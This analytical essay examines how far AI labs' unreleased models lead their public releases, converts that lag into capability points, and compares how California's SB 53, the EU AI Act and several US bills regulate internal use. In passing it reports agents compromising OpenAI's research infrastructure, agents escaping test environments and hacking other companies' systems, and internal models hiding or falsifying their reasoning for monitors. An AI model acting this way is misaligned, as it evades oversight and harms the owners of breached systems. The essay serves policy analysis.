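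Two other cases from 2025 are easier to interpret. A version of Google's Deep Think that reasoned for hours reached the gold-medal standard at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad. The faster version that subscribers received in August reached bronze level on the same problems, by Google's own evaluation. Less thinking time was probably an important reason for the drop. Meta entered a version of Llama 4 tuned for conversation on LMArena, a leaderboard where people vote for the better of two answers. It ranked second, while the version that developers could download ranked 32nd. Most of that difference must have come from post-training.

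How long such a gap lasts depends partly on its cause. A gap that comes from inference compute should close without a new release, because customers can often buy more compute and its price is falling. If the gap comes from a better model, customers can't use that model until its developer offers it.

### Release dates in 2026

Any estimate of the lag depends on the starting point. In *How useful is the information you get*, a post on the safety group Redwood Research's blog, Buck and Anders note that OpenAI finished pre-training GPT-4 about seven months before its release. They also say that OpenAI kept o1, its first reasoning model, secret for ten months. But GPT-4's seven months include the post-training that any product needs. First internal use is a better starting point, because from then on the developer benefits from a model that its customers don't have.

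| Model | Inside the company | Limited release | General release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | In use from 24 February | 7 April | Never |
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | In extensive use before release | 9 June, as Mythos 5 | 9 June, as Fable 5 |
| Anthropic's "Model 2" | In heavy use, probably by mid-July | None | None planned |
| GPT-6 Astra | In training by 20 July | 3 September | In the days that followed |

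Anthropic's selected partners waited 42 days for Mythos Preview, while ordinary customers waited 105 days for a model of similar ability, Fable 5. In between, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, both weaker than Mythos Preview, so anyone who followed only the general releases would have seen steady progress and missed the larger jump.

The lag can also grow after a release. On 12 June, three days after the launch, the American government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The German broadcaster DW reports that the order included Anthropic's own foreign employees. Global access returned on 1 July, according to Bove (2026) in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. That was 127 days after Mythos Preview went into internal use.

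OpenAI's dates are less exact. Its report *Research acceleration* (2026) describes restrictions on training from 20 July, after AI agents had compromised the company's research infrastructure. Astra was already in training by then, 45 days before its limited release. *Path to Astra* (2026) says OpenAI paused certain frontier training for two weeks. An OpenAI spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the pause, followed by extra time spent on safety, delayed the release by some weeks.

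OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says staff could use Astra widely as a coding agent only after it had passed alignment tests and gone through an initial period of restricted use. OpenAI released it to a limited set of organisations on 3 September and planned to give paying customers access within days, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). OpenAI had already restarted a large reinforcement learning run for future versions of Astra on 28 August.

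Anthropic may never release Model 2. It told Axios that it regularly trains exploratory versions it doesn't intend to release (*Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, 2026). Customers can still get such a model's abilities through another model. The risk report that disclosed Model 2 covered the period up to 15 July, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, and Fable 5.1 was on sale by the start of September. If Fable 5.1 was at least as good as Model 2, customers were about seven weeks behind Anthropic's staff, or longer if staff had started using Model 2 before mid-July.

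Ordinary upgrades seem to reach release faster. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* reports that outside testers at Apollo Research received a first version of Claude Opus 4.6 on 24 January, 12 days before its release. Britain's AI Security Institute began testing Opus 4.5 on 13 November 2025, 11 days before release. Anthropic staff may have used both models earlier, so these are minimum lags. Still, the longest documented waits of 2026 were for the models whose hacking ability most worried their developers.

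### Abilities that customers never receive

The idea that released models trail research models by a single delay doesn't fit hacking well. Most customers still can't get Mythos Preview's full hacking ability from Anthropic, more than nine months after the company's staff began using that model, because Fable's filters pass hacking requests to weaker models. OpenAI likewise planned to give a small group of testers access to Astra's most advanced cybersecurity functions first, and more defenders access later.

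Anthropic and OpenAI have deliberately created two frontiers for one ability, hacking. The separation may not last, because open-weight models are only about six to seven months behind the best closed models in hacking, and the developers of open-weight models can't check who uses them. Customers might get the ability from a competitor's free model before Anthropic or OpenAI decides to sell it.

In most other kinds of work, such as ordinary programming, the evidence from 2026 is consistent with a single frontier that released models reach after a delay. Anthropic reported at launch that Fable 5 performed effectively as well as Mythos 5 in sessions that triggered none of its filters.

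### Converting months into capability

A lag in months shows how long customers wait, but not how much better the private model is. If capability rises at a steady pace, the private lead is roughly

lead in index points = points gained per year × delay in years

The table uses three rates: 14 points a year (Epoch AI's earlier trend), about 21 (the rise in the record over the year to November 2026), and 28 (double the earlier trend).

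| Delay | At 14 points a year | At 21 points a year | At 28 points a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six weeks | 1.6 | 2.4 | 3.2 |
| Three months | 3.5 | 5.3 | 7.0 |
| Ten months | 11.7 | 17.5 | 23.3 |

A 3.5-point lead would be hard to detect because it is little more than the margin of error on a leading model's score. Users would easily notice a 7-point lead. Epoch AI compares an 8-point gap to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

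The gap between internal and released models can grow even if the release delay stays constant. Suppose a company always releases a model three months after its staff start using it, and the pace of progress starts at 14 points a year and doubles annually. The internal model leads the released one by 3.5 points in the first year, 7 in the second and 14 in the third. Outsiders would also be slow to notice the acceleration, because it would appear in released models three months late.

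If a developer's staff get a new model every T weeks and customers get each one d weeks later, staff are on average d/T models ahead. With a delay of 12 weeks and a new model every 24 weeks, staff have a newer model half the time. With a new model every 12 weeks, they are always one model ahead, and with one every four weeks, they are always three ahead. Anthropic released Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2 about 11 weeks apart on average. If staff had used each one for six weeks before its release, they would have been a version ahead a little over half the time.

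Some evidence suggests that the pace is rising because the laboratories use their own models for research. By mid-August, according to OpenAI, AI agents in its research organisation were running for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour. Before June, agents had run for less time in total than people had worked. The median researcher by agent usage was using more than $600 of inference a day at customer prices, and researchers were running more experiments each than at any time since records began in January 2025.

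None of this means that research went 3.1 times as fast. An agent's hour may be worth much less than a researcher's, and OpenAI's compute had also grown. People intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. OpenAI expects overall progress to rise more slowly than these measures. METR's estimate that AI had sped up research at Anthropic about 1.9-fold comes closer to measuring the pace of progress. Even if research goes twice as fast, the index may not rise twice as fast, because new ideas still have to wait for large training runs.

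Holding one model back doesn't necessarily slow the research frontier much. On 7 August, OpenAI restricted work on Astra because of early signs that it had reached a critical level of hacking ability. During the following week, the chips allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59.2%, while the allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the drop. These figures imply that Astra-class models had been using about a quarter of the compute in the workloads OpenAI analysed, and that total use fell by only about 2%, although the experiments on other models may have been less valuable.

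### How large the private lead is now

Estimates of the lead differ partly because people measure different things. Mills reported on 24 November that Anthropic and OpenAI have unreleased models "far more powerful" than their public ones. She relies on more than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates. They are well placed to know, and there are too many to dismiss as a few disgruntled employees. But they are anonymous, those most worried about safety may be the most willing to talk, and none puts a number on "far more powerful". The companies replied to her about safety and the pace of releases, but didn't address the size of the lead.

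The sources also gave a reason to expect longer delays. They told Mills that the most advanced internal models sometimes hide their reasoning or write a misleading version of it for the people monitoring them. A company that can't tell whether a model is safe can't set a release date for it, so if this problem remains unsolved, a delay of months could become a permanent restriction.

Mills also cites the year's mathematical results, including the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, as public signs of what private models can do. These results are evidence of an advantage, but as with the o3 preview, heavy use of inference compute may explain part of it. *Living One Model Ahead* (Liberty, 2026) describes a result on the Navier–Stokes equations, announced on 8 September, for which OpenAI used a model it called "significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra" and ran on the order of 10,000 agents at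 once. Few customers could afford that many agents even with the same model, so the result may owe as much to inference compute as to a better model.

Anthropic's account of Model 2 suggests a smaller lead, at least in the summer. Mowshowitz's commentary, *Anthropic Risk Report*, quotes the company's view that Model 2 was "somewhat more capable than Mythos 5", and that this was a much smaller step than the one from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview. The two accounts are compatible because Mills's sources spoke four months later, after what she describes as breakthroughs that shocked researchers.

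Buck and Anders give the most specific estimate. Buck's median guess is that working inside an AI company is as useful as knowing today what outsiders will learn over the next two and a half months. He reports that company staff he asked gave a similar median, but calls for a proper survey. The figure describes a lead in useful information, especially about safety, rather than in model capability. It also assumes a well-connected outsider who already hears many rumours. Someone who relies on press releases would be further behind.

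The post argues that competition keeps the lag short. OpenAI could keep GPT-4 to itself for months because the company was far ahead, but a company with a close rival loses customers by waiting. The post warns that the trend could reverse if AI-assisted research let one company pull clearly ahead. It probably dates from the spring, before the autumn's results, because it describes Mythos Preview as a model Anthropic had no plans to release.

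Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a technology podcast, expects that reversal. In *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, Patel (2026) starts with the incentives of a leading company whose models help build their own successors. A public release requires filters, user interfaces, secure arrangements with cloud companies, legal work and extra training in skills such as making slides, none of which helps the company build its next model. He also expects releases to become less popular, and to risk a strong reaction from governments, once new models start to replace office workers. He thinks the company will eventually expect to make more money by reaching superintelligence first than by selling somewhat more of its current models.

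The 2026 record supports the first part of this argument. Mythos Preview and Astra both reached the public late because their developers were working on safeguards, and that work will probably grow as models become more dangerous. The idea that companies will lose interest in selling has less support. The head of OpenAI's coding product, whom Liberty quotes, described Astra as probably the company's "biggest competitive advantage while it wasn't generally available" and credited it with bringing some plans forward by six months. OpenAI had a strong reason to keep Astra private but released it anyway. Sales also help pay for the chips that the next model needs.

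Patel and the Redwood post therefore disagree more about timing than about incentives. Both predict that a company safely ahead will release less. In November the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI were roughly level on Epoch's index, so neither company could be confident that any public lead would survive a long delay. Their unreleased models may be further apart, but outsiders can't check.

The best current estimate is that research-stage models are six weeks to three and a half months ahead of released ones in most abilities. At last year's pace, that is about 2 to 6 index points. The upper end is a substantial lead, though probably smaller than Mills's sources had in mind. Their account is a good reason to think the lead has grown since the summer, but it isn't enough to calculate by how much.

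### Disclosures that would narrow the disagreement

The easiest useful disclosure for a developer to make is the date when its staff first used a model widely. Anthropic published this date for Mythos Preview, so it evidently doesn't consider such dates too sensitive. If every system card included the date, outsiders could calculate each model's delay between wide internal use and release, and see whether the delay was getting longer.

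Detecting a growing gap requires test scores for the best internal model and the best released one, with the same tools and inference budget, because dates alone can't show it when the pace of progress is changing. Anthropic already calculates its own version of Epoch's index for its system cards and could add its unreleased models to the same chart. A company worried about helping competitors could give the scores to an auditor or publish only a range. A lead of 2 to 6 points would fit the delays seen in 2026. A lead of 15 points would be more than a year of progress at the earlier trend and would support the account from Mills's sources.

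When a private model solves a famous problem, its developer could publish the compute used and try the same problem on the best released model, with the same number of agents and the same time. If the released model also succeeds, the private model's advantage came mainly from its budget. If it fails repeatedly, the private model is probably better at that kind of work. These runs would be expensive, but the developer could limit them to a few of the cheaper results.

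OpenAI has argued that companies should have to report publicly on their progress toward AI that improves itself, and plans to keep reporting even without such a rule. Scores every three months would be especially informative, because Patel predicts that the lead will grow and a single score can only show how large it is today.

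## Whether a model should count as frontier before release

On the best evidence from 2026, a developer's staff can use a new model for six weeks to three and a half months before ordinary customers can. A law whose duties begin at release doesn't cover that period. Lawmakers disagree about whether that gap matters, and so about whether duties should begin when the developer starts training a model, when its staff start using it, or when outsiders get access.

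Under a compute threshold, a model counts as frontier once its training compute exceeds the threshold, even if no one ever sells it. This can happen before its developer has any duties, so the dispute is less about the label than about which duties come with it and when they begin.

### Waiting for release

Release exposes people to a risk they never agreed to. Before release, a developer knows who its staff are, can log what they do and can switch the model off. Once the model is released, millions of strangers can use it, and some will try to misuse it.

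Release also has a clear date, while internal use begins gradually, with small experiments and snapshots of an unfinished model. Requiring a full review of every exploratory version would mainly burden research, including safety research.

An analysis from the California State Assembly quotes a warning that early precautions based on limited evidence might prove ineffective or unnecessary. The same passage warns that waiting for better evidence could leave society unprepared if capabilities increase suddenly.

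American practice in 2026 has mostly concerned release. According to the Center for American Progress, the government asked OpenAI to start GPT-5.6 with a limited preview for trusted partners, then cleared a broad launch in July. The request covered which outsiders could use the model but didn't address how OpenAI's own staff used it.

### Starting earlier

A model can do damage before it is released. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from the office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, quotes her complaint that companies' models "break out of test environments and hack other companies' systems". Thieves can also steal unreleased weights, and a model that helps build its successor may pass on faults that nobody has noticed.

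If a law requires testing and government review only for released models, developers have a reason to keep their models private. Such a law could therefore widen the gap between internal and released models, and so reduce the share of dangerous work that it covers.

Patel goes further and argues that a company that doesn't trust a model with the public has even less reason to let it build the next one. He thinks the problems a developer must solve before release are a subset of those it must solve before using a model this way. This is only partly right, because a filter that stops a determined stranger from getting weapons advice does little to protect a laboratory whose staff aren't seeking any. Monitoring supports his argument better, because a company that can't tell what a model is doing for a customer probably can't tell what thousands of copies are doing in its own data centre.

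Duties could begin even earlier, at the training stage. California's vetoed SB 1047 would have required developers, before training a model, to have safety protocols and a way to shut it down. At that point there is no finished model to test, so early duties have to cover things like security, planning and notice to the government.

### What California requires

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) imposes different duties at different stages. A company becomes a "frontier developer" once it has begun training a model with enough intended compute. "Deploying" the model means making it available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software. Sharing it mainly for help developing or evaluating it doesn't count as deployment.

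By this standard, Anthropic's internal use of Claude Mythos Preview was not deployment, and neither was giving the model to government testers. The limited release in April was deployment, on a plain reading, because the partners used the model for real defensive work.

Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a model. The report must give the model's release date, intended uses and restrictions. Large frontier developers must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and describe how much outside evaluators were involved.

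Large developers have further duties that don't depend on deployment:

- They must publish a framework that explains how they review risks before using a model "extensively internally", protect unreleased weights, and manage the risk that a model circumvents oversight.
- They must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. The default is every three months, but a company can set another reasonable schedule.

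According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), these provisions account for the risks that models can create even if only employees use them. But the law doesn't define "extensively" or give the state power to stop internal use, and the public can't read the summaries. A company that assesses the risk badly but honestly, and follows its own framework, may comply in full.

The incident reporting rules also leave a gap. A frontier developer normally has 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. But loss of control counts as such an incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, and a "catastrophic risk" involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. If an agent escapes from a test, breaks into another company's server and copies some files, the developer may not have to report it unless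 the model also deceived the developer in a way that showed a much greater catastrophic risk.

The law's defenders can reply that its main purpose is to gather evidence. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes the law's approach as trusting companies to design their own precautions while letting government check their claims. But the report says California needs to strengthen its information about serious incidents and its response to AI that fully automates AI research.

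### When the European rules begin

The EU's AI Act depends much more on whether a model has reached the market. Article 3 defines "placing on the market" as first making a system or general-purpose model available on the Union market. "Making available" means supplying it for distribution or use in the course of a commercial activity, whether or not anyone pays. A free model therefore counts, and a limited release to selected European companies probably does too. A model used only by its developer's staff has not obviously been placed on the market.

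The EU AI Act excludes some research and development through three provisions. Its definition of a general-purpose AI model leaves out models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. Article 2(6) exempts models developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, but not testing in real-world conditions.

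Ordinary internal work is harder to classify. Under Recital 97 of the EU AI Act, the duties should not apply when a company uses its own model for purely internal processes, as long as these are not essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. An unreleased model that maintains the software behind a public chatbot might count as essential to a product. Whether a model used to build the chatbot's successor also counts is debatable, and a recital only helps to interpret the law.

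The duty to notify the Commission before training ends can be reconciled with these exemptions because it falls on a "provider", which for these models means a company that develops one and places it on the market. A company that plans to sell its model in Europe should therefore notify early, but one that intends to keep its model to itself has a good argument that it need not.

The exemptions became a pressing issue after OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in 2026 that agents had escaped test environments and hacked other systems. The Next Web reported in October that the Commission had asked both companies how they contain and test their models, and that some lawyers thought the research exemption meant the Act did not cover such tests. On 4 December Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations as soon as that month.

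The Act's text gives the lawyers some support. Article 2(8) explicitly mentions testing, and the Act defines real-world testing as testing a developer intends to do outside a laboratory or simulation. A test that was supposed to stay inside a simulation doesn't fit that definition well, even if it went wrong.

However, the exemption covers only activity before a model reaches the market, so it is a poor fit for tests of a model already on sale. Article 55 also requires providers of models with systemic risk to address risks from development, as well as from sale and use. The exemption is therefore strongest for a model that its developer never sold and weakest for a new experiment on an existing product. Other European law still applies even where the exemption does, and breaking into somebody's computer can be illegal whatever the purpose of the test.

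### The FRONTIER Act and its rivals

Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, on 23 July 2026, with the Democrat Lori Trahan among its sponsors. The House referred it to two committees the same day, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) listed no further action as of early September.

The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) takes its definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and deployment almost unchanged from California's SB 53, so it too covers a company once training starts. But it goes further on what happens before deployment.

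| | SB 53 | FRONTIER Act, July text |
|---|---|---|
| Registration | None | Large developers must register before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model |
| Internal-use summaries | Every three months, or on a schedule the company sets | Every three months, or on a schedule the regulator accepts |
| Loss of control | Reportable if it causes death or injury | Always reportable |
| Usual deadline for incidents | 15 days | 72 hours |
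| Outside review of internal use | The company describes its own approach | A licensed verifier reports on the very largest developers at least every six months |
| Power to halt internal use | None | Emergency orders |

An agent that escaped from a test without hurting anyone would probably count as a loss of control under the federal bill, so its developer would have to report it.

The emergency power is the largest difference. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a model's development, deployment or internal use after finding an "imminent catastrophic risk". The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) explains that a provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the Secretary made a new finding. These limits protect companies from an indefinite ban based on an outdated finding, but they suit sudden dangers better than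 gradual ones. For example, a model that slowly takes over more of a laboratory's research might never cause an obvious emergency.

The July version would also have stopped states from adding their own transparency, audit and incident-reporting requirements for catastrophic risk. Trahan has since revised the bill, and Obernolte is not formally attached to the new version. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the revised bill with two bills that appeared at the start of December and finds that none of the three overrides stronger state laws.

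Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require government approval before companies could release advanced models. The SAFE AI Act, from Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer, would place government evaluators inside companies to test models before internal use and before release. CAISI, the government's testing centre, could also require limits on how fast a company's models improve and a minimum level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues consider SAFE the strongest of the three bills, but note that most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months. That is longer than the time since Mythos Preview was first used internally.

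Other proposals remain closer to a release test. In September, three senators were negotiating a bill that would let the government block the release of unsafe models, although they had published no text (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). In October, a draft bill that Anthropic had circulated to lawmakers leaked. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) argued that the bill could make it harder to stop a dangerous release. Anthropic agreed to revise it (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*).

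### Waiting before a model helps to build another

Six weeks after the leak, Anthropic's chief executive took a stronger position in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). He still considers a pause in AI development infeasible and undesirable, but thinks the industry has to slow down enough to proceed safely. He wants companies to assess risks each time they begin training a new frontier model or using it internally, and wants the government to be able to block either step.

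He also proposes a waiting period, at first perhaps 60 to 90 days, during which a company could not use a significantly more capable model to improve future frontier models. A qualified agency could make it much longer. The wait is meant to prevent AI from building its own successors without human understanding, and it would not restrict routine uses such as filtering training data. Anthropic is voluntarily trying a 14-day wait.

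The proposal delays a company's use of a private model for AI research but doesn't require the company to release it. Staff could still use the model for products or mathematics, so the gap in access could stay the same. The gap in capability should grow more slowly, because each model would start contributing to the next one later. The company would also gain less from keeping a model private, since the model couldn't speed up its research during the wait.

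If "significantly" meant three points on a capability index, a company could improve its model by two points at a time and never have to wait. Comparing each version with the last one that completed a wait would prevent this.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, likes the idea of waiting periods but thinks this one is too short. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, gives the group's median estimates of how far each measure would delay two milestones:

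| Measure | Full automation of AI research | Automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

The estimates for the longer wait generously assume that it begins in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement. They are uncertain but suggest that the wait would gain months rather than years.

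Lifland objects to Amodei's wider plan because Lifland's group expects making superintelligent AI safe to take many years of slower progress. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so the United States probably can't go slowly enough without an international agreement. The group would pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate an agreement. It would also rather cap the computing power companies use for AI research than block models above a capability threshold, because capability rules depend on disputed judgements about safety.

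A pause in research would eventually close most of the gap if companies kept releasing what they had already built. A cap would only narrow it, because the same delay amounts to fewer index points when progress is slower.

Patel accepts Amodei's waiting period but wants the model to be publicly available throughout. Under his proposal, no company could use a model to build its successor until the public had been able to use it for at least 90 days. He hopes this would expose faults, alert governments to new abilities and stop any one company from gathering too much power in private.

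This is the only proposal that directly rewards release. It also has the most obvious loophole, because somebody must decide whether the public version is similar enough to the private one. Patel would let a company use Mythos once it had released Fable, and would let public models refuse to do advanced AI research, so customers could still lack some of the private model's abilities. His rule also gives a company a reason to hurry, since every week spent on safeguards delays its research by a week. A regulator would have to check those safeguards before starting the clock.

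### One model under each set of rules

Suppose a company finishes training a model on 1 March, using more than 10^26 FLOP. Its staff use the model from that day for ordinary engineering and AI research, and customers get it on 1 July. Suppose also that the company is large enough to fall into the top category under every law, that nothing goes wrong, and that the two bills in the table are already fully in force.

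| Rules | By 1 March | From March to June | By 1 July |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Publish a framework and review risks before extensive internal use | Send at least one internal-use summary on the default schedule | Publish a transparency report |
| EU AI Act | Notify the Commission if it plans to sell the model in Europe | Nothing clear if the use is purely internal | Meet the full duties for systemic risk |
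| FRONTIER Act, July text | Register and publish a framework | Send at least one internal-use summary and give a licensed verifier access | Publish a transparency report |
| SAFE AI Act, draft | Let government evaluators test the model | Keep within any limits CAISI has set | Undergo testing before release |

The MONITOR Act would require approval by 1 July. If the company never released the model, most of the last column would no longer apply, and the European law would lose much of its effect.

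The waiting-period proposals determine when the model may help build its successor. The dates are based on the assumption that Amodei's waiting period starts when the model is finished.

| Rule | Earliest date | Customers on that date |
|---|---|---|
| No wait | 1 March | 122 days from getting the model |
| Anthropic's 14 days | 15 March | 108 days from getting it |
| Amodei's 60 to 90 days | 30 April to 30 May | 62 to 32 days from getting it |
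| Patel's rule | 29 September | Have had it for 90 days |

A company might change its release date in response. If it released the model after six weeks, on 12 April, a 90-day wait would mean that customers got the model 48 days before the researchers building the next one. The 14-day wait would still end four weeks before release, so it is useful practice but too short to let customers benefit before staff.

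### What would settle the dispute

The disagreement is partly about how often internal use goes wrong. Companies could report every case in which a model left its test environment or evaded monitoring, along with how many hours their agents had worked. Several years of complete reports with almost no harm would make it much easier to defend a rule that counts models as frontier only after release, though the incidents of 2026 are already evidence against such a rule.

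The value of Patel's amendment depends on how many faults the public finds that staff miss. The flattery in the GPT-4o update, which OpenAI had missed in testing, became clear within three days. If most serious faults appear that quickly, two or three weeks of public use may be enough. If staff find nearly all of them through internal use, Patel's rule adds little safety to Amodei's, though it would still narrow the gap.

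Anthropic's experiment could help measure how much waiting slows research. During the 14 days, the company could record which research tasks staff would have given to the new model and how long those tasks took with the old one. If the old model were only slightly slower, the wait would delay research little but also achieve little. A large difference would mean a substantial delay and show that a new model contributes a great deal to its successor before the public has seen it.

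The Commission or a court needs to decide whether the European research exemption covers an escape during testing. No measurement can determine how much delay to useful research is worth accepting to reduce a small chance of catastrophe. But people who disagree about that tradeoff can still agree to protect the weights from the start of training, assess the model before staff use it widely, and publish the results at release.
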